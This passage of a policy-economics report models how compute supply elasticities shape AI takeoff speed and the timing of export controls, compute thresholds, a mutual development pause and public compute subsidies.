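Spending provides another check on the return to capability. By the paper's formula, this return equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. With a share of 20%, as in the earlier example of research inputs, the return is 3% to 6%. A return of 15% would require a share of at least half, even with a multiplier of 0.3. This method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, and no company has published the share.

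An experiment by METR also suggests that AI agents doing research run out of good ideas quickly. Agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The returns to human work diminished much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run.

Even a real acceleration could be short-lived if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in training. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total compute use falls to 55% of its original level, a 1.8-fold gain. Further improvements to that process could never bring the gain above twofold.

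### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic the following month. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability* (Faridi, 2026) traces the remarks to the *Financial Times* and gives the wording as "significant factor".

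Both accounts can be true. If AI adds 30% to research effort in a year when keeping the same pace takes 30% more effort, AI is a major factor in that year's progress but the pace doesn't change. In that case the software loop is working, but its strength is below 1. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant gains that came after the October assessment, and a lab's chief has a reason to emphasise its momentum. Neither account includes a number a forecaster could compare with the 15% threshold.

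### How scarce supply weakens the revenue loop

When Cunningham and colleagues add revenue to their model, they assume that 1% more output produces 1% more new compute, which holds only if prices don't rise. The adjustment below combines their rule with the supply curve from the first section and is not in their paper.

Let spending on new compute rise by *b*, the price by *p* and the quantity by *q*, all in logs. Spending is price times quantity, so *b* = *p* + *q*. Producers respond to the price with *q* = *e*·*p*, where *e* is the elasticity of supply. Substituting *q*/*e* for *p* gives

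*q* = *b*·*e*/(1 + *e*)

If *e* is 0.2, 1% more spending buys only one sixth of a percent more compute, and the rest goes on higher prices. If *e* is 2, it buys two thirds of a percent more. The same factor, *e*/(1 + *e*), multiplies the strength of every loop that runs through purchases of compute.

To see whether this matters, a forecaster needs the strength of the revenue loop at unchanged prices. Cunningham and colleagues did not estimate it, but their figures allow a rough guess. AI developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, which is 0.078 in logs for each point. Revenue then strengthens AI in two ways:

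- It pays for training compute, which raises capability directly. This part has a strength of 0.078 × 6.5, or 0.51.
- It pays for experiments and AI researchers, which improve algorithms. If these make up 70% of research spending, as in the earlier example, this part has a strength of 0.36.

The revenue loop's total strength is then 0.87. Adding the software loop's 0.56 gives:

| Elasticity of supply | Software loop | Revenue loop | Total |
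|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.14 |
| Unlimited | 0.56 | 0.87 | 1.43 |

With these inputs, the total passes 1 when the elasticity of supply is about 1. A forecaster who assumed unlimited supply would predict a self-sustaining acceleration, but short-run scarcity prevents it.

The 0.87 is probably too high, because it is calculated as if all revenue growth came from better models, when some came from customers gradually adopting existing ones. But it could also be too low, since investors fund most of the developers' spending and may do so well before revenue arrives. The loop also weakens if AI improves mainly at tasks with checkable answers, such as optimising algorithms, and not at the broader work that customers pay for.

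Even a total above 1 wouldn't bring a fast takeoff through this loop. The elasticity of 2 applies only after new plants open, so revenue earned today may take three years or more to have its full effect on compute. By contrast, a better algorithm can come into use within weeks.

One company can avoid much of the discount by outbidding others. By the first section's estimate, a buyer with an eighth of the market faces a supply elasticity of 8.6, so about 90% of its extra spending buys more compute. A leading developer could therefore accelerate for a while even if the industry as a whole could not, because most of its extra chips would come from rivals and other users of compute.

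### Can software progress outrun scarce compute?

If the revenue loop is weak, a fast takeoff has to come mainly from software. But researchers test ideas by training models, so a shortage of compute could stop the software loop too. Whether it does depends on how well labour, human or artificial, can replace compute in research.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If *σ* is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for missing experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers eventually achieves almost nothing.

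Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this implies once AI can replace human researchers. Let *A* be the efficiency of algorithms and *F* the research effort that compute and labour produce together. Then

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^*φ* · *F*^*λ*

Here *φ* is the direct effect of earlier discoveries and *λ* the return to research effort. Compute stays fixed, but better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows with *A*. Explosive growth then requires:

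| Relationship between compute and labour | Condition |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (*σ* > 1) | *φ* + *λ* > 1 |
| In between (*σ* = 1) | *φ* + *λ* × labour's weight in research > 1 |
| Complements (*σ* < 1) | *φ* > 1 |

The condition for substitutes is plausible. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition for complements fairly implausible, because if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could already produce an explosion.

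#### Evidence from four labs

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each lab's ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the rental price of compute.

The estimate of *σ* was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, with each experiment sized in proportion to the lab's largest training runs. The estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative *σ* is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which experiments and labour are perfect complements.

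The estimates conflict because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while training runs grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute as its price fell, as they would if it could replace staff. But they also spent a growing share on near-frontier experiments as those became more expensive, presumably because staff could not replace them.

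Neither estimate is reliable. The labs don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, this assumption could bias both results, though a constant error would not. The assumption is especially damaging for the second estimate, because a fixed ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The first estimate relies on raw compute, but if that were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

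#### How high is the ceiling?

Complements put a ceiling on the speed of progress, but the ceiling may be high. Tom Davidson made this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ* and equal weights on compute and labour, multiplying labour by *L* while compute stays fixed multiplies the pace of progress by

(0.5 + 0.5·*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

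When *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows, which leaves a maximum of 0.5^(1/*ρ*):

| *σ* | *ρ* | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | × 1.8 | × 2.0 | × 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | × 2.4 | × 4.9 | × 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | × 2.8 | × 10 | × 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | × 3.0 | × 18 | × 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | × 3.2 | × 32 | None |

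Epoch AI researchers had cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies that AI research could never go more than about six times as fast without more compute. Davidson found any maximum below ten implausible. With unlimited brilliant researchers, a lab could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failures early and optimise every part of the software, whereas a factory has far fewer such options.

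Davidson also objected that estimates like this one typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company.

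Davidson's best guess is that *ρ* lies between −0.2 and 0, a range in which compute would slow an explosion only in its later stages. But in the table, progress with 1,000 times the labour is already three times as fast at *ρ* = 0 as at *ρ* = −0.2.

The most important disagreement is over whether better algorithms let a lab with fixed compute run more experiments. Davidson points out that they also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the lab can run more of them. If algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for experiments and for AI researchers at the same rate, *F* grows in proportion to *A*, and the condition for explosive growth becomes *φ* + *λ* > 1 even for complements. But Whitfill and Wu explain that if experiments must keep up with the largest training runs, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same, because better algorithms make the experiments and the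 training runs more efficient by the same factor.

Davidson replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. This is good evidence against a rigid limit but not against a milder one, because the number of researchers was also rising quickly and could have hidden the effect.

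Overall, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance of a software explosion despite compute limits. A software explosion here means that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. That wide a range is reasonable because we can conclude so little from the four labs' data.

### Three paths for takeoff

To see how supply and the software loop interact, suppose algorithms initially improve threefold a year and compute is fixed for at least two years. The log growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *A*^(*r* − 1), where *r* is the strength of the software loop. On the first of three paths, *r* is 0.56, as in the calibration. On the second, it is 1.2. On the third, *r* is 0.56 for two years, then rises to 1 just as new factories double the supply of compute.

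| Path | Algorithmic progress in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce compute, weak software loop | × 2.5 | × 1.9 | × 1.6 |
| Scarce compute, strong software loop | × 3.5 | × 5.2 | × 12 |
| Delayed compute, software loop strengthens | × 2.5 | × 1.9 | × 6.1 |

Scarce compute gradually slows progress if the feedback loop is weak, but a strong loop accelerates progress even without more chips. A forecast based on compute alone would miss that acceleration.

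On the delayed path, progress in the third year would be only 1.7-fold without the new chips. Doubling compute makes the AI researchers more capable and lets more of them run more experiments, raising research effort about 3.2-fold. The chips also double effective compute directly, so it grows about twelvefold that year. Until the factories open, a forecaster would see the same progress as on the path that keeps slowing down.

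Some algorithms may also be useful only with enough compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*)·*T*, where *A* is algorithmic progress and *T* is training compute. If *A* is 8 and *T* is 4, capability is 16, and half of the algorithmic progress is unused. Doubling compute then quadruples capability to 64. If algorithms worked equally well at every scale, capability would only double, from 32 to 64.

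This would make the strong-loop path more like the delayed one, with algorithms improving quickly but capability rising only when chips arrive. Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt it. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to keep scaling up. In a long chip shortage, they would have more reason to look for ones that work well in small runs, as academic labs already do.

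Current evidence fits the weak-loop path best, but the delayed path starts out the same way and should be taken seriously. The software loop seems to be getting stronger, and several large chip and memory factories should open in 2027 and 2028. The strong-loop path is harder to rule out than the 9% estimate suggests, because the threshold varies a lot with the rate of algorithmic progress. OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining during the 2026 chip shortage could be an early sign of the strong-loop path, though the company may only have been catching up.

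Among forecasters METR surveyed in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Forecasters can update these estimates by tracking the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers and the opening dates of new chip factories. If that share passes half before the factories open, the new chips could arrive when AI research can make the most of them.

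## What responsive supply implies for the timing of governance

The chip factories due in 2027 and 2028 will affect both how fast AI improves and how well AI policies work. Many policies act on compute, and companies adapt at different speeds. Buyers can stock up before a rule takes effect, chip designers can switch products within weeks, and manufacturers can open new factories after a few years. A policy's effect after one year can therefore be very different from its effect after five.

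### Buying ahead of export controls

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2024, just before new controls closed the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers, according to Epoch AI.

That one month of purchases could have postponed much of the controls' effect. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that one million of Nvidia's H200 chips would provide about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could produce in 2026, which puts domestic output at the equivalent of about 250,000 H200s. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than China's best chip, Huawei's 910C, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, so that output is equivalent to about 330,000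 910Cs. If each used six to eight stacks of HBM, as Nvidia's H200 and B200 do, December's shipment would last about three years, or less if some of the memory went into other products.

### Chips can change buyers within weeks

In January 2026 the US began considering licences for Chinese companies to buy the H200, a chip Nvidia released in 2024. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them. The rule also capped exports at half the volume shipped to customers in the US. The Institute for Progress estimated that this cap would allow at most about a million chips, while AI Frontiers thought it could allow as many as two million.

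A few weeks of uncertainty about whether Beijing would approve imports of Nvidia's H200 chips were enough to change what TSMC's factories made. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it stopped production to wait for approval. CNAS reports that Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, for which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had confirmed orders. Later that month, after getting Chinese approvals, Nvidia said it was restarting H200 production.

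The Institute for Progress calculates that the memory in 100,000 H200s could instead go into 75,000 B200s, because an H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight. The B200 is much more powerful, so American customers would lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained. These are maximum figures, which assume that memory makers can't increase output at all.

The trade-off becomes weaker as supply becomes more flexible. When the US blocks exports, the price of chips falls slightly, other buyers take part of the freed capacity, and producers make fewer chips than they otherwise would. The table uses the elasticities from the earlier worked examples (1 for demand, and 0.2 for supply in the first three years and 2 after that):

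| Effect of blocking exports of 100 chips | First three years | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chips for other buyers | 83 | 33 |
| Fall in total production | 17 | 67 |

CNAS argues that every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. This is nearly right during a shortage but a poor approximation once manufacturers have time to adjust their plans.

### When Beijing restricted the chips too

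Few H200s reached China even after the US allowed them. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing let in a limited number in August, but that most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

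AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that is about 90,000 chips. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Those 600,000 contain about 3.6 million stacks of HBM, which neither country was using during a memory shortage. Many of these chips probably came from Nvidia's existing stock, though, so they didn't all displace newer ones.

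Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. On 15 November the US announced a rule restricting this, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents as a way to stop companies from getting around the export controls. Data centres abroad now need a licence to use controlled chips if they provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, unless the buyer is American. The rule took effect four days after the announcement, which left little time to stock up.

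### Do controls speed up a rival's supply?

CNAS thinks scarcity strengthens the case for export controls. When chips are plentiful, a country that blocks exports mainly loses sales, but in a shortage its own companies can use the chips it would have exported. The Carnegie Endowment adds that a lead in compute can grow over time through the revenue loop. AI Frontiers estimates that the US has at least nine times as much compute as China.

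ITIF (2025) argues that controls backfire by giving Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips. A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose China makes the equivalent of 250,000 H200s a year and would import another million if it could. If the US blocks all the imports and the same elasticities apply in China, then:

| Compared with free imports | First three years | After three years |
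|---|---|---|
| Price of chips in China | × 3.8 | × 1.7 |
| China's own output | × 1.3 | × 2.9 |
| China's total supply of new chips | −74% | −42% |

Both sides could therefore be right, but about different periods. The controls do most of their damage in the first few years, and the higher price then encourages Chinese factories to replace part of the lost supply. A long-run elasticity of 2 may be too high for China, especially if it can't buy the best chipmaking machines.

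CNAS replies that Beijing was already spending billions on its own chip industry. ITIF itself quotes an estimate that, starting long before the controls, China has probably spent as much as the CHIPS Act provides almost every year since 2014. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 also suggest that it would protect its chipmakers whatever the US did. The controls probably do speed up Chinese production, but by less than the table implies.

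The memory shortage could also help Chinese suppliers. According to the Institute for Progress, American PC makers have been looking to the Chinese company CXMT for ordinary DRAM. Export controls did not directly cause those sales, but the revenue could help CXMT pay for new factories.

### How many models will a compute threshold cover?

Some legal rules apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The EU AI Act, for example, has extra rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. As compute grows, more models pass such a threshold, so a regulator's workload depends partly on the supply of chips.

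Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of each year's largest training run from the cost of the hardware, its performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then estimates how many models will come close to that size and how many will be smaller, based on the pattern since 2010. The counts include only "notable" models, such as highly cited or widely used ones.

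| Scenario | Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 | By 2030 | First model above 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 10 | 61 | 2029 |
| Median | $200 billion | 30 | 235 | 2028 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 80 | 528 | 2027 |

The scenarios also differ in how many developers build large models, so compute supply explains only part of the range. In all three, performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year however much developers spend, so the forecast has almost no price response. Epoch AI did check whether there would be enough electricity, and so cut its first estimates of the 2030 budget by about a third in the median scenario and by half in the aggressive one. Even after that cut, the aggressive scenario needs about 700 GW for training alone, compared with the roughly 100 GW that Epoch AI expected for all AI.

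Training compute grows 4.6-fold a year in the median scenario. If every developer doubled its budget and chip prices stayed on trend, models would reach any given threshold five and a half months sooner. If prices responded to the extra demand, models would reach it only about one month sooner with the short-run elasticities used above, and less than four months sooner with the long-run ones.

These differences matter most for thresholds near the size of the largest training runs. In Epoch AI's median scenario, a run of 10²⁶ operations would be about average by 2030, so a year's delay in chip supply would have little effect on whether most new models exceeded that threshold. The same delay could determine whether any model exceeded 10²⁸ operations.

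#### The record so far

The median scenario had 10 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2026. Epoch AI's later list of 33 models above 10²⁵ includes only two above 10²⁶, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude is speculative. But the list stops in mid-2025, so it can't show whether the forecast was too high.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, whereas the median scenario assumed growth of 18% a year. It also found that developers are disclosing less about their most capable systems. When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in tests. With errors that large, a regulator relying on public information could easily put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold.

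A second forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, puts the number of models above the EU's threshold at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The EU could raise the threshold, for example to 10²⁶ operations, to keep the number manageable, but better algorithms could then let capable models stay below it. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithms become between 1.8 and 5.3 times as efficient each year. After one year, a developer could therefore match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 2×10²⁵ to 6×10²⁵. A chip shortage gives developers more reason to look for such savings, so during a shortage the models below a 10²⁶ threshold could become more capable while fewer models than expected exceed it.

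### A pause with a time limit

A pause in AI development also has to account for growing compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a scenario in which a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research. Each worries that the other will secretly resume development.

If the follower cheats, it catches up through its own research and by learning from the leader's existing technology. The second source provides 81% of its progress at first but shrinks as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. During the pause, compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A secret programme that starts later therefore catches up sooner:

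| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Time needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

The leader has to detect the programme within that time. In the paper's example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. A cheater who gets caught ends up in the race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of escaping detection is at most

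(2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 68%

So inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching it in time. If monitoring would produce *m* findings a month on average and catching up takes *w* months, the chance of escape is exp(−*m*·*w*). To keep this below 68%, *m*·*w* must be at least 0.383.

Monitoring costs each country 27·*m*, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this limit gives a minimum catch-up time of 6.9 months. The actual catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which enough monitoring would cost more than the countries would accept.

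The date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring lets cooperation last until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the two countries also commit to the same safety research, the limit moves to month 25.5. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement also can't start if the follower has as much compute as the leader and catches up entirely through its own research.

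Slowing the follower's access to chips delays its catch-up only modestly. Halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, compared with 14.9 for halving the rate at which it learns from the leader's technology.

#### What if the pause reduces chip orders?

The doubling of compute every six months is an assumption of the model. *Agreements Have a Clock* acknowledges that slowing AI development could change investment. If developers expected to do less research, they might order fewer chips, and the time limit would change.

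By month 18.9, compute has grown 8.9-fold. If it doubled every twelve months instead, it would take until about month 38 to grow that much. But factories already under construction would still open, so growth might not slow immediately:

| Growth of compute during the pause | Approximate limit on cooperation |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months throughout | Month 19 |
| Slows to every 12 months after month 18 | Month 20 |
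| Slows to every 12 months after month 12 | Month 26 |
| Doubles every 12 months from the start | Month 38 |

This rough calculation, which is not in the paper, counts only the compute available when the secret programme starts. Slower growth during the programme would push the last three dates back by about four months. A limit at month 38 matters only if the pause lasts at least 45 months, because the cheater needs about seven months to catch up. The pause in the paper's example is too short, at 36 months, but the limit would matter for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a pause from 2035 to 2040.

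Because of factory lead times, a fall in orders at the start of the pause could come too late to change the limit much. Orders might not fall at all. In the model, AI labs use half of their compute to improve their systems, and during the pause they could switch that half to safety research or paying customers.

With the elasticities used above, if that half of demand disappeared, rents would fall by 44% and compute in use by only 11% in the first three years. Low rents would discourage new factories but also make a secret programme cheaper.

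#### Unused compute when the pause ends

Critics of pauses argue that they let compute build up, so that progress is faster when development resumes. The paper's equations support part of this argument. Without a pause, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming top human experts in every field. Suppose both countries pause for two years at the start of this period, and compute doubles every six months again once they restart:

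| Growth of compute during the pause | Compute at the restart | Time to finish after the restart | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | × 16 | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | × 4 | 11 months | 17 months |

In the first case, a two-year pause delays the end of this period by only about a year, and society then has much less time to respond to each advance. Fewer chip orders would reduce both problems.

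A pause can still be worthwhile if researchers use the time to make AI safer. In the paper's scenario, a two-year mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the danger continues until both finish, the chance falls only from 99% to 79%. These probabilities come from illustrative assumptions about risk and safety research, so they can't settle whether a pause is a good idea, but they show that extra compute at the restart doesn't necessarily cancel the benefits of a pause.

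### Subsidies during a shortage

CNAS worries that high prices will shut academics out, and it recommends more funding for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers access to compute. Congress approved $30 million to continue NAIRR through fiscal year 2026, while large cloud companies planned to invest around $690 billion in AI.

At the October 2025 price of $1.70 an hour, $30 million would rent about 2,000 H100s for a year. By March 2026 the price had risen to $2.35, and the same money would rent fewer than 1,500. NAIRR would have needed about $41 million to rent the original 2,000.

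A programme of this size is too small to affect the market price. A much larger one would bid against private buyers for the same chips. Suppose governments added $70 billion to a $700 billion market in which everyone else had a fixed budget:

| Effect of the subsidy | First three years | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | +1.6% | +6.6% |
| Price of compute | +8.3% | +3.2% |
| Compute for unsubsidised buyers | −7.6% | −3.1% |

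In the first three years, about five sixths of the compute the subsidised researchers gain comes from other users. That could still be worthwhile if the research benefits the public more than the uses it displaces. But a government that wants more compute in total would do better to pay for new capacity, for example by guaranteeing to buy a factory's output.

The money also has to go to the binding constraint. Extra chips, for example, help little if local restrictions block the data centres that would house them. CNAS warns that allied governments could all subsidise the same bottleneck while neglecting less visible inputs, and suggests coordinating through Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain partnership.

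Government funding for factories is also hard to time, because a factory funded in 2027 might open around 2030, possibly in the middle of a glut. Public research programmes could then buy compute cheaply and help keep the factories busy.

### When to use each measure

| Measure | Timing rule | Conditions | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Give little notice, and expect the largest effect before the rival's new factories open | The rules also cover key components and rented compute | They give the rival's chipmakers a protected market that may outlast the shortage |
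| Compute thresholds | Decide how to update the threshold before new chip factories open | Developers report their training compute, and regulators also test capabilities | Better algorithms can make dangerous models possible below any practical threshold |
| A mutual pause | Limit new chip capacity about two years before the pause, and review the agreement before catch-up time becomes too short | Each country can count the other's chips and detect secret training in time | Countries that can't yet agree to pause are unlikely to agree to limit chip production even earlier |
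| Public compute | In a shortage, keep purchases small and fund future capacity; buy more once supply expands | Subsidies go to the binding constraint, and governments can keep their commitments for several years | Researchers who can't afford compute now may leave the field before it gets cheaper |
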